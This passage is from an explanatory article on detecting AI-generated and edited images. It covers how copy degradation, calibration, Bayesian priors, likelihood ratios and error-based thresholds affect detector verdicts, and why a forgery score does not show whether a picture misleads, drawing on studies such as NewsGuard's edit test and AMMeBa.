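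Small edits were especially difficult to detect. In one case, someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph of a shopfront and submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems both flagged the edited photograph and accepted the original. B-Free gave the edited version the higher score in 13 of 20 such pairs, but classified both pictures correctly in only four.

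Yu and colleagues had no clean copies of most of the fakes, so their test cannot show how many misses were due to degradation and how many to unfamiliar generators or small edits.

### Training on pictures from the web

One remedy is to train detectors on pictures that have already circulated. For *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) used AI models to extract 2,884 generated images from fact-checking articles. They added images from 19 recent generators and matched the fakes with similar genuine pictures from news sites and social media.

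Versions of RINE and SPAI that had already trained on images from Twitter were then trained further on the fact-check pictures from the web and the new generators' images. Across nine test collections, RINE's average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.5% and SPAI's from 75.5% to 84.6%. When RINE trained on the generators' images without the fact-check pictures, its results improved on new generators but worsened on three of the four collections of circulated pictures.

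Updating a detector on new data can also erase some of what it learned earlier. When Pantsios and colleagues updated RINE with only the new data, its accuracy on Chameleon, a collection of realistic images from online art communities, fell from 79.6% to 66.2%. Mixing in 5% of the older training data brought it back to 78.6%. The new data also contains labelling errors. In a manual check of 300 images, about 8% of those labelled AI-generated had wrong or uncertain labels, including genuine photographs that the fact-check had described as out of context.

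A detector trained on web pictures can still become too specialised. Yu and colleagues trained one, PE-518, on three large collections that included pictures from social networks. Its balanced accuracy was 99% on test pictures from one of those collections, WildRF, but only 61% on the researchers' own collection, where it caught 23% of the fakes.

### Deciding that a copy is too degraded

A small file size relative to an image's dimensions is an early warning that a detector may misclassify it. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that images its detectors misclassified had a median of 0.257 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.359 for the others. A 720 × 540 JPEG of 100,000 bytes, for example, has about 0.257. This figure should not be used as a cut-off, because plain scenes naturally compress well, and a screenshot saved as a PNG can be large yet retain few of the original traces.

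A better approach is to test the detector on known pictures in a similar condition:

1. Find the largest available copy, crop away any surrounding post and save the result without further compression.
2. Choose ten genuine photographs and ten fakes of the suspected kind, all of which the detector classifies correctly as clean files.
3. Give these 20 pictures the same treatment as the suspicious one. Match its dimensions and JPEG quality, and include a screenshot or a trip through the same app if it had one.
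4. Run the detector again. If it misclassifies more than two of the ten photographs or more than two of the ten fakes, treat the copy as too degraded for that detector.
5. If the detector passes, trim a few pixels from the edge of the suspicious picture and test it again. If the verdict changes, don't rely on it.

The limit of two errors is a practical choice, not an established standard. A detector that guessed at random would pass step 4 only about 0.3% of the time, but 20 pictures are too few to measure a detector's error rates. The last step matters because a small change can reverse individual verdicts without affecting the overall detection rate. Yu and colleagues ran a detector called DDA on two versions of 126 fakes, one with the surroundings cropped out and one with them blurred. DDA caught 43 fakes in each version, but its verdicts differed between versions for 16 of the 126.

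A checker who has no time for this test should assume that a photograph of a screen or print, or a screenshot of a heavily compressed post, is too degraded for tests that rely on fine pixel traces.

When a detector cannot reliably judge a copy, the correct result is "inconclusive", even if the detector returns a confident score. After repeated sharing, SAFE classified 99.1% of fakes and 98.9% of genuine photographs as real, so its "real" verdict on a shared picture gives almost no information about whether the picture is genuine. An inconclusive result applies only to that copy and that detector, so a larger copy or a check of shadows and perspective may still settle the question.

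Trained analysts also need the option to answer "unknown". *Deepfake-Eval-2024* used that label when neither the source nor the picture supported a verdict. In a second review of 269 images, the reviewers disagreed about 9% of them, and in every disagreement one reviewer had chosen "unknown".

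## Turning a forgery score into a probability

A result of "97% AI" is usually a raw score, not a 97% chance that the picture is fake, and raw scores measure different things in different tools. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026) describes one detector whose scores can be positive or negative, with the decision boundary at zero, and another whose scores run from 0 to 1. A third tool averages the highest 1% of pixel values in its heat map, so a small suspicious patch can produce a score of 0.97.

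Many synthetic image detectors first calculate a number *z*, called a *logit*, and convert it to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A logit of 3.5 becomes 0.97. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, show what the logit would mean in an ideally trained detector:

*z* = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(fakes / genuine pictures in the training data)

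The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the picture is fake than if it is genuine. Even an ideal forgery score combines this ratio with the share of fakes in the training data, which is often half. The score therefore gives the right probability only if fakes are equally common among the pictures being checked.

### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the share of fakes among pictures with that score. For example, if 200 test pictures score about 0.97 and 140 of them are fake, a calibrated tool would give them 0.70 instead. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the score and the actual share of fakes, across the whole range of scores.

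A detector can rank pictures almost perfectly and still be badly calibrated. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, the best detector had an AUC of 0.996 on 2,000 faces but a calibration error of 0.127. Platt scaling, which converts the scores with a smooth S-shaped curve, reduced the error to 0.032. Isotonic regression, which uses rising steps, reduced it to 0.008. Both conversions were fitted to faces from the same collection, so the errors may be higher on other pictures.

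In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) calibrated a face detector on fakes it detected well, then applied the same conversion from score to probability to faces from 21 generators. The average error was 0.033 on generators where the detector's AUC was above 0.85, but 0.451 where it was below 0.60. The conversion treats a low score as a sign that a picture is genuine, but fakes from an unfamiliar generator can also get low scores.

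About 100 labelled frames from the new generator were enough to reduce the typical error to between 0.03 and 0.05. This makes the percentages more accurate but doesn't improve the detector's ability to find fakes. For example, if 30% of pictures are fake, a tool that gives every picture a score of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish real pictures from fake ones.

Yang and colleagues suggest the simpler repair of adding one fixed number to every logit. They can estimate that number from a small sample of new pictures, even without labels. The method assumes that the logits of all the new fakes have shifted by about the same amount, and it can't improve the ranking of pictures. A fact-checker who has only one viral picture from an unknown generator can't estimate the number this way.

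### Bayes' rule

To turn a detector's result into a probability, a checker needs to know how likely the picture was to be fake before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Prior odds* are the odds that an image is fake before the test, and *posterior odds* are the odds after it. A 10% chance of being fake is odds of 1 to 9. For a simple flag, the likelihood ratio is the share of fakes that the detector catches divided by its false-positive rate. If it catches 90% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine images, the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 by 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance that the flagged image is fake.

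The table shows the same detector's results on 1,000 pictures:

| Fakes among the pictures checked | Fakes flagged | Genuine pictures flagged | Chance that a flagged picture is fake | Chance that an unflagged picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% | 9.5% |

The same calculation corrects an ideal score of 0.97 from a detector trained on equal numbers of fakes and real photographs. When half the pictures are fake, that score means odds of about 32 to 1 that a picture is fake. If only 2% are fake, the odds fall to about 32 to 49, or a 40% chance.

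Accuracy on a balanced test hides this effect. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, the best single detector and a combination of five scores each classified 94.7% of the faces correctly. The single detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of the genuine faces, while the combination wrongly flagged 6.6%. If 1% of pictures were fake, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's.

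Likelihood ratios are often much lower than 18 for pictures that have circulated online. The table gives ratios calculated from the test by Yu and colleagues, and is based on the assumption that 10% of the pictures being checked are fake. FakeVLM is a language model trained to detect generated images.

| System | Fakes caught | Photographs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance of a fake after a flag | Chance of a fake without a flag |
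|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 | 81% | 4% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 12 | 56% | 7% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 | 13% | 7% |

FakeVLM detected more fakes than any of the other 23 systems, but it also flagged half of the real photographs, so a flag from it is only weak evidence that an image is fake.

These ratios are the same for every flagged picture, although a score just above the threshold is usually weaker evidence than one near the maximum. With enough test pictures, a checker can calculate a ratio for a narrow range of scores instead. If 6% of fakes and 0.2% of genuine pictures score between 0.96 and 0.98, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 30.

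### Choosing a prior

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), which explains the same arithmetic for AI-written text, points out that the prior has to be set before examining the item. A newsroom's records are a good source. If 30 of the last 200 pictures from its tip line were fake, 15% is a reasonable prior for the next one. Published fact-checks can also help, but they over-represent pictures that someone already found suspicious. The share of fakes in a test collection is no guide, because the collection's developers chose that share.

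Selecting which pictures to test can change the prior a great deal. Suppose 2% of the pictures in a social media feed are fake, and a checker selects 60% of the fakes but only 10% of the genuine pictures for testing. The selection has a likelihood ratio of 6, so about 11% of the selected pictures are fake.

Judging an image by eye may be much less informative. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), participants judged whether possible legal evidence was real or generated. They recognised 70.9% of the fake receipts but also called 51.3% of the real ones fake. A judgement of "fake" therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, which would raise a 2% prior to less than 3%.

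Selection can also make the detector's published false-positive rate wrong. If a checker picks pictures with unnaturally smooth skin, and the detector reacts to smooth skin too, it will flag more of the genuine pictures in that group. If it flags 20% of those genuine pictures instead of 5%, its likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 4.5, and the chance that a flagged picture is fake falls from 69% to 36%.

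When the prior is uncertain, the checker can repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate. If the two answers lead to different decisions, the detector's score isn't enough to choose between them.

### High AUC, few fakes caught

AUC summarizes performance across every threshold, including those that raise too many false alarms for practical use. Suppose 5% of genuine photographs score higher than every fake, perhaps because their owners sharpened them with AI, and the rest score lower than every fake. The AUC is 0.95, but any threshold that flags only 1% of genuine photographs misses every fake. In a less extreme case, where the scores of fakes and genuine photographs form bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches about half the fakes at a 1% false-positive rate.

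*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports both the AUC and the share of fakes caught at that rate, because false alarms on genuine pictures are damaging in content moderation. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) tested chatbot models on AI-made misinformation images at a looser threshold, with a 5% false-positive rate. Most of the models caught less than 30% of the fakes, though Claude Opus 4.6 caught about 69.5%.

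A detector's default threshold can also be too strict. Gushchin and colleagues found that the LASTED detector had an AUC of 0.81 on their hard images but caught only 12% of the fakes. It flagged fewer than 0.05% of the real images, so a flag is strong evidence of a fake, with a likelihood ratio above 240, but the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that an image is real.

### Setting a threshold by the cost of errors

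The right threshold depends on what the checker will do with the result. If a false accusation is *k* times as harmful as a missed fake, the checker should call a picture fake only when the posterior odds that it is fake are above *k* to 1.

Suppose a newsroom considers it ten times as harmful to publicly call a genuine photograph fake as to miss a fake. It should call a photograph fake only if the chance that it is fake is above 10/11, or 91%. With a prior of 10%, this requires a likelihood ratio above 90, so a flag with a ratio of 18 isn't enough. If the newsroom is only deciding which pictures to examine more closely, and missing a fake is five times as harmful as an unnecessary examination, a chance above 1/6 is enough. With the same prior, this requires a ratio of only 1.8. The newsroom can therefore use the same detector with a low threshold for starting an investigation and a much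 higher one for making an accusation.

A checker can also set a threshold using only genuine photographs, without knowing which generator to expect. The method in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) works like this for a 5% false-positive rate:

1. Run the detector on 19 genuine photographs similar to those it will have to judge.
2. Use the highest of the 19 scores as the threshold.
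3. Flag a new picture only if its score is higher.

If the threshold is the highest score among 19 genuine photographs, a new genuine photograph from the same kind of source has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm, because each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. A 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 photographs. These rates are averages over many possible sets of photographs, and one unlucky set can give a threshold with a much higher rate. The method also fails if later photographs have been through different apps or editing programs.

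### Small tests

A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. If its true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms on 15 independent genuine images is (1 − *p*)^15. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 18%, so 18% is the one-sided 95% upper limit on *p*. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, a false-positive rate of 18% would give its flags a likelihood ratio of 5. A picture with a 10% prior probability of being fake would have a 36% probability after being flagged.

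| Genuine images tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The second row matches *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of 100 images, 79% of them fake. The commercial detector TruthScan and the chatbot model Claude Opus 4.8 both accepted every genuine image, but there were only 21.

Larger tests leave some uncertainty too. Gemini's ratio of 38 in the earlier table depends on ten false alarms among 638 photographs. The 95% range for its false-positive rate is roughly 0.75% to 2.9%, so the ratio could plausibly be from about 21 to 80. This range is too narrow, because the 638 photographs came from only 89 web pages, and photographs from the same page tend to have been processed similarly.

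### Agreement between two detectors

A checker can multiply two detectors' likelihood ratios if their errors are independent, but tools trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. If both learned to treat sharp, uncompressed photographs as fake, both will flag a genuine photograph that is sharp and uncompressed. The second flag then adds less evidence than multiplying the ratios would suggest, and it adds none if both tools are the same detector under different names.

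In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran three open detectors on 2,000 images from GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs from Flickr. One detector wrongly flagged 336 of the photographs, and another wrongly flagged 110 (5.5%). If their errors were independent, the second detector would have flagged about 18 of the 336 photographs. Ali's counts imply that it flagged 32 or 33, nearly 10%.

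Because the two detectors share some errors, the second flag is weaker evidence when it follows the first. The second detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of about 14 on its own, but only about 8 after the first detector has flagged the image. With a prior of 10%, the first flag raises the chance of a fake to 36%. The second raises it to about 82%, instead of the 89% that a ratio of 14 would give. The detectors were trained on different collections, but both were built on an image model called SigLIP2, which may explain some of the shared errors. Ali warns that overlap in training data may become a bigger problem as models grow.

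Agreement that a picture is real can also be misleading. In the test by Yu and colleagues, 37% of the fakes were judged real by at least 18 of the 24 systems. Flagging a picture if either of two tools flags it catches some fakes that one tool would miss, but also wrongly flags more real photographs. When they added a visual detector to a general-purpose AI model in this way, the typical increase was 9.4 percentage points in fakes caught and 9.0 points in photographs wrongly flagged.

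Some services combine several detectors into one percentage, which can hide a technical failure. The combined system in *Fusion Under Component Failure* gave a one-pixel test image a 99.85% chance of being AI-generated, even though four of the system's five scores were missing and the only working detector had rated the image 0.019. A second piece of evidence is more useful if it comes from something unrelated to the first detector, such as an earlier copy of the image or inconsistent shadows.

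### Likelihood ratios in forensic science

Forensic laboratories have used likelihood ratios for other kinds of evidence for years. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) says this approach applies to all forensic disciplines. The Netherlands Forensic Institute had used it throughout its work since 2010, according to the institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). Its examiners usually express the strength of the evidence in words, such as "much more probable".

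The examiner and the court have separate jobs. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) explains that the examiner reports how strongly the findings support one explanation over another, while the decision also depends on the prior odds and how serious each error would be. An examiner who reports "97% fake" has already assumed prior odds, perhaps without realising it.

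Researchers have applied the method to images too. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) lists face comparison among the fields with published systems, and *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) cites work from 2011 on identifying cameras from sensor noise. For AI-generated images, *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Guillaro, De Rosa et al., 2026) presents QuAD, a method that calculates a likelihood ratio that accounts for the quality of each copy. QuAD fits one bell curve to the logits of genuine pictures and another to those of fakes, with the position and width of both depending on image quality. The ratio is the height of the fake curve at the observed logit divided by the height of the genuine one.

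For example, suppose that among undamaged images, fakes have an average logit of 3 and genuine pictures an average of −3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 2. A logit of 2 then gives a likelihood ratio of about 20. If damage brings the averages to 0.5 and −0.5, the same logit gives a ratio of only about 1.6.

Guillaro and colleagues tested QuAD on 9,646 copies of 162 viral pictures. Its balanced accuracy averaged 70.3% across six detectors, compared with 63.0% for averaging the scores of all copies. They also measured how well the results worked as probabilities, using a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer. Plain averaging had a penalty of 1.27, worse than the 0.69 for answering "50%" every time. QuAD reduced the penalty to 0.63, barely better than that, although B-Free with QuAD reached 0.35.

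QuAD multiplies the ratios from different copies as if they were independent, though Guillaro and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they are not. Twenty damaged copies with a ratio of about 1.65 each would give combined odds of roughly 22,000 to 1, even though they all come from the same picture. The combined odds may lead to the right verdict, but they greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

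A likelihood ratio also depends on which two explanations the checker compares. If a detector flags 90% of generated images and 5% of ordinary photographs, the ratio for a flagged image is 18 when the checker compares those two explanations. If the detector also flags 60% of real photographs that their owners sharpened with AI, the ratio is only 1.5 when the checker compares a generated image with a sharpened photograph.

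## Why a forgery score does not settle whether a picture misleads

Even a perfectly calibrated probability of forgery would not show whether a picture misleads, because viewers can form accurate beliefs from an edited picture and false ones from an unedited picture with a misleading caption.

### Altered or unaltered, misleading or accurate

Real pictures fill all four combinations:

| | Does not mislead | Misleads |
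|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | A news photograph of Israeli soldiers beside an Iranian missile in the West Bank, as a news outlet published it | A 2012 photograph from Mali, shared as a picture of women who had fought off the Islamist group Boko Haram |
| Altered | Georg Berg's portrait of four men in traditional Swiss dress, edited to separate them from the background | A photograph of the British MP Nadia Whittome, with her placard changed from "refugees welcome" to "rapists welcome" |

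The edit to Whittome's placard, which Full Fact reported, reversed a political message by replacing one word. If the word measures 60 × 20 pixels in a 1,200 × 800 photograph, the edit covers 0.125% of the picture. Changing "refugees" to "everyone" would affect about as many pixels and leave much the same traces, so a localiser could produce nearly identical heat maps for a malicious edit and a fairly harmless one. As described earlier, Google's tool labelled Berg's portrait as AI-generated.

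The Mali photograph appears in *Debunking photo-fakes*, a report by the trade site journalism.co.uk on a fact-checking conference. One of the women wore a T-shirt with the Malian flag, which helped expose the false story.

If one person posts the Mali photograph with its true place and date, and another posts the same file with the Boko Haram story, only the second post misleads. A detector that analyses only the file must return the same score for both, however accurate it is.

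Some pictures are both altered and out of context. *Debunking photo-fakes* also describes a photograph that supposedly showed American tanks near the Ukrainian city of Mariupol. The tanks were in Texas, and someone had added Ukrainian symbols to them. A localiser might find the added symbols, but the picture would have misled viewers about the location even without them.

A more recent example is a picture said to show the crowd at the Unite the Kingdom march on 16 May 2026. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) reports that the picture had a SynthID watermark and had been online since at least February. The February date is enough to disprove that claim, as well as another that the picture showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. The watermark alone would not be enough, because it could come from a harmless edit.

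### NewsGuard's test of light and heavy edits

In May 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test that separates harmless edits from harmful ones. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) took 15 authentic pictures related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth. They had AI tools edit each picture in two ways:

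- The light edit improved the lighting and blurred "unnecessary elements" in the background.
- The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike to a ship or smoke to a nuclear site.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each edited five of the pictures. The researchers cropped the visible watermark out of Gemini's versions, then ran all 45 pictures through five commercial detectors. They counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated".

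| Detector | Genuine pictures flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 73.33%, or 60% by NewsGuard's count |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| AI or Not | 6.67% | 87% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93.33% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |

Together, the five detectors flagged genuine pictures in 10 of 75 tests, or 13.33%. Hive and Sightengine raised no false alarms but missed the most heavy edits. NewsGuard reports that Hive caught nine of the 15 heavy edits, which is 60%, but gives its rate as 73.33%, which would be 11. Hive ranks fourth of the five on heavy edits either way.

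The comparison between light and heavy edits is the most relevant to whether a picture misleads, because only the heavy edits changed the meaning. Judging from the percentages, the detectors flagged light edits in 47 of 75 tests and heavy edits in 55 or 57, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a heavy edit as a light one. ScamAI flagged more light edits than heavy ones.

A likely reason is that chat-based tools often regenerate the whole picture, so a request for better lighting can leave as many traces as a request to add a missile. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told Blachez and colleagues that applying any AI filter to a real image results in it being labeled AI-manipulated. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its basic model was meant to flag only heavily edited or fully generated pictures. The companies define a positive result differently, and neither definition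 depends on whether the picture's meaning changed. In 35 of the 45 cases, at least one detector disagreed with the others.

The sample was only 15 pictures, so ScamAI's six false alarms are compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%, and even zero false alarms wouldn't rule out a high rate. All the pictures concerned one war, and Blachez and colleagues used the free or cheapest version of each detector. The test is a poor way to rank the five products, but it is good evidence that a detector can flag a picture after a cosmetic edit.

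People have already used such results to discredit genuine material. After rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he posted a video of himself in a café. Hive gave the video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and social media users cited the score as proof that he was dead. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was genuine. According to Blachez and colleagues, a filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background slightly and triggered the result.

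### How often misleading pictures are altered

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed count of misleading pictures, but its data collection ended in November 2023. Its 83 trained raters classified claims from 135,838 English-language fact checks. About 80% of recent claims relied on a picture, video or audio recording. For the claims with images, the raters recorded how each image supported the false claim.

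The study used three main categories. A *context manipulation* gives false details about the picture, such as its date or place. A *content manipulation* changes or generates the scene. A *text-based image* presents a false claim as writing and doesn't need any particular scene behind it. Context manipulations were the most common throughout the period with enough data, and content manipulations were the least common. AI-generated images were a tiny part of the content manipulations until early 2023, but by the end of the study they were nearly as common as ordinary Photoshop edits.

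The definitions suit the question of whether pictures mislead, because an edit counted only if it helped to support the false claim. Cosmetic retouching did not count. If someone posted another person's Photoshopped joke as real, the raters treated it mainly as a context manipulation, because the missing context caused the false belief. A forgery detector could correctly flag such a picture as edited, but the edit would not be the main reason it misled people.

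In most context manipulations, the false claim was written on the picture itself, which makes it easy to share because people don't have to copy a caption. A checker who crops out the text to get a cleaner detector result should keep a record of the text, since it may be the only false part of the picture.

AI fakes have become much more common in fact-checkers' work since then. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October, says they make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 24% for January 2025 to March 2026, compared with 8% for a study period one year earlier.

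The 24% is a share of all Full Fact's checks, including those of written claims, and it counts cases in which AI was only suspected, so it is not the share of misleading pictures that are generated. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 such checks, 66 of videos and 46 of still images. If that figure covers the same checks, still images with confirmed or suspected AI made up about 10% of Full Fact's output. Only 33 of the 112 checks gave a definite verdict that AI was involved, and another 13 used "almost certainly" or similar wording.

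Out-of-context pictures may therefore still be more common than AI fakes, even though AI fakes have increased. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes out-of-context pictures as the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. It cites another source for this and does not make a new count, so it is weaker evidence than a repeat of the *AMMeBa* survey would be.

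### How fact-checkers' choices affect the counts

All these figures describe the pictures that fact-checkers chose to write about. Suppose 1,000 misleading pictures are circulating: 800 out of context, 100 altered and 100 generated. If fact-checkers cover 5% of the out-of-context pictures, 10% of the altered ones and 20% of the generated ones, they publish 40, 10 and 20 checks. Generated pictures then make up 29% of the checks but only 10% of the misleading pictures.

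Fact-checkers' attention can shift quickly. Dufour and colleagues found that the average number of fact checks per AI-generated image rose sharply in early 2023, when a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, then fell back to about the level for images edited in other ways. They removed duplicate images from their counts of each category, but that could not correct for fact-checkers' decisions about which images to check.

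Full Fact chooses claims partly by how widely they have spread, whether they could harm people and whether they are useful teaching examples. The charity also checks posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged, and it often drops investigations that reach no firm result. Dropping them could raise the share of AI fakes among the remaining cases as watermarks spread, because a watermark makes a firm result easier to reach. In 13 of the 112 cases, the fact-checkers found a Google watermark that only a SynthID reader could detect. The increase from 8% to 24% may therefore reflect better evidence as well as more fakes.

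Other errors reduce the count of AI images. The raters for *AMMeBa* relied on the fact checks, so they did not record a picture as AI-generated if the fact-checker had not noticed that it was. Dufour and colleagues noticed several apparent examples. They also found that links to the original posts often stopped working, and they suspected that the most harmful posts disappeared most often.

### What news agencies permit

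News agencies have long had to decide which alterations are acceptable. The Associated Press (AP) lets photographers crop a picture, convert it to black and white, and modestly adjust its tone and colour. They can also lighten or darken parts of it, as photographers used to do in a darkroom, and remove scratches from a scanned print or specks caused by dust on the sensor.

AP forbids adding or removing anything in the scene. Photographers can't digitally blur a background, remove red-eye from a portrait or change colour and contrast so much that the scene looks substantially different. In 2023 AP also barred its staff from using generative AI to add or remove elements of a photograph. Reuters has similar rules, and in 2015 it told freelance photographers to send only pictures saved as JPEGs by their cameras, with minimal processing.

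NewsGuard's light edits blurred the background, which AP's rules forbid. Blachez and colleagues considered these edits cosmetic, and for many claims they would be, but a blurred background can hide a street sign or a bystander. An AP picture editor could therefore reasonably reject a picture that a fact-checker would call accurate.

The news agencies' rules govern how a picture is made, which makes them easier to enforce than a rule against misleading people. In March 2024, several agencies withdrew a family portrait of the Princess of Wales after noticing signs of editing, including a misaligned part of a child's sleeve. They did not have to show that the edits had misled anyone about the family.

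Tone is harder to regulate because the same adjustment can correct a dim exposure or change the impression a picture gives. Dufour and colleagues recount that in 1994 *Time* magazine darkened a police photograph of O. J. Simpson for its cover, which made him look more sinister. Readers could see the difference because *Newsweek* printed the same photograph. A test that detected only a change in brightness could not establish whether the change was fair.

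### DARPA's work on meaning

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, recognised early that pixel tests have limits. It started its MediFor programme to combine tests of digital, physical and semantic integrity in one automatic assessment.

A successor programme called SemaFor, short for Semantic Forensics, covered text, audio and video as well. It had three goals:

1. Detect whether someone has generated or manipulated the material.
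2. Attribute it to a source, for example by checking whether a news report really came from the named organisation.
3. Characterise it, which means judging whether someone made or altered it for a malicious purpose.

DARPA gave a generated face with mismatched earrings as an example of a semantic error. Such errors can expose a fake that has no obvious pixel traces, but they are still evidence about how someone made the picture. The Mali photograph has no such errors.

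The third goal, detecting malicious purpose, comes closer to the missing step, but purpose does not determine whether a picture misleads. A joke can mislead people once someone reposts it without the original caption, and a malicious fake can fail to convince anyone. Purpose is also hard to infer from pixels, as the weak results of Nguyen and colleagues showed.

### Checking pictures against captions

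Other researchers have tried to detect out-of-context pictures by comparing each picture with its caption. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, early methods looked for inconsistencies between the two, while later ones also retrieved related pictures and text from the web.

COSMOS, which Aneja, Bregler and Nießner introduced in 2021, needs two captions for the same picture:

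1. A neural network finds the objects in the picture and works out which one each caption describes.
2. If both captions describe the same object, a language model compares their meanings.
3. If the meanings differ enough, the program reports that one of the captions is out of context.

For example, one caption might describe a crowd as protesters in Madrid and another as football fans in Rome. The check in step 1 matters because two captions can differ without conflicting if one describes the crowd and the other a police van. The program's reported accuracy was 85%, but it doesn't determine which caption is false. A checker who has already found two conflicting captions through reverse image search probably doesn't need software to notice the conflict.

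Progress also depends on realistic examples, which are slow to collect. NewsCLIPpings, another 2021 collection, uses software to replace the photograph in a genuine news item with a similar one, such as a different photograph of the same politician. These mismatches are harder to detect than random ones, but the software only looks for a close match, whereas a propagandist chooses a picture that makes a particular lie convincing. Dufour and colleagues criticise similar artificial pairs in COSMOS because they "lack the intent and bespoke curation" of real ones.

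VERITE, from 2023, uses real cases from fact-checking articles and addresses a shortcut in older collections, where a program can score well without looking at the pictures if false captions tend to use more emotional words. VERITE pairs each genuine photograph with both a true caption and a false one, and also pairs the true caption with a wrong photograph. A program that uses only the captions or only the photographs therefore cannot tell the true pairs from the false ones.

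A plausible caption can still be false. If someone posts a 2019 photograph of a protest in Paris and says it was taken this morning, the picture and the caption still match. Only outside evidence, such as a copy from 2019, can show that the date is false, which is why later methods search the web.

Detectors that search for evidence can also score well without checking the facts. In *Similarity over Factuality* (2025), Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues measured how closely a picture and its caption resembled the search results, then gave these measurements to simple classifiers. The classifiers matched or beat some much more complex systems on NewsCLIPpings and VERITE without checking whether the facts agreed. Similarity is a dangerous basis for a verdict, because a false claim that has spread widely also produces many similar search results. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*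 reports that earlier research had not established whether such detectors help the people who have to use them.

### Checking the scene without a caption

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the caption and has an AI agent check whether the scene in the picture is factual. The agent inspects the picture, searches the web, reads pages and compares similar pictures. It can then return to a detail that the search has made important, such as a badge or a sign. Its verdict doesn't depend on how the picture was made, so a generated image of a documented event counts as "supported".

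The researchers collected 10,174 pictures, some from the web and some generated with deliberate factual errors, and used 1,527 of them for testing. The table compares three systems, and its last column shows how often the explanation met a strict standard for sufficient evidence.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, looking at the picture only | 75.9% | 3.7% |
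| Agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.6% | 42.9% |
| Agent using a small model trained for the task | 79.1% | 52.3% |

Searching improved the evidence far more than the verdicts. Better evidence matters to a fact-checker, who can verify a cited source but not a model's impression of a picture. Even the agent with the best evidence failed the strict standard nearly half the time. It also rejected about 20% of the factual scenes and accepted 22% of the false ones.

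Leaving out the caption makes the method unsuitable for many viral posts. Given only the Mali photograph, the agent might correctly identify the scene, but it could not detect that someone had posted it as a picture from the fight against Boko Haram. A checker would have to supply that claim and compare it with the agent's findings.

### Finding edits that change the meaning

Ordinary localisers look for any altered area. Tan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Manipulation Localization*, set out to find small edits that change how people understand a picture. They produced 4,899 examples as follows:

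1. Software outlines the most noticeable object and divides it into three to five areas.
2. It hides each area in turn, and an AI model writes a caption for each version.
3. A language model compares these captions with one for the full picture. If hiding an area changes what the caption says about the main subject, that area is important to the meaning.
4. The language model writes an instruction for a negative change to the most important area, and an image model carries it out.

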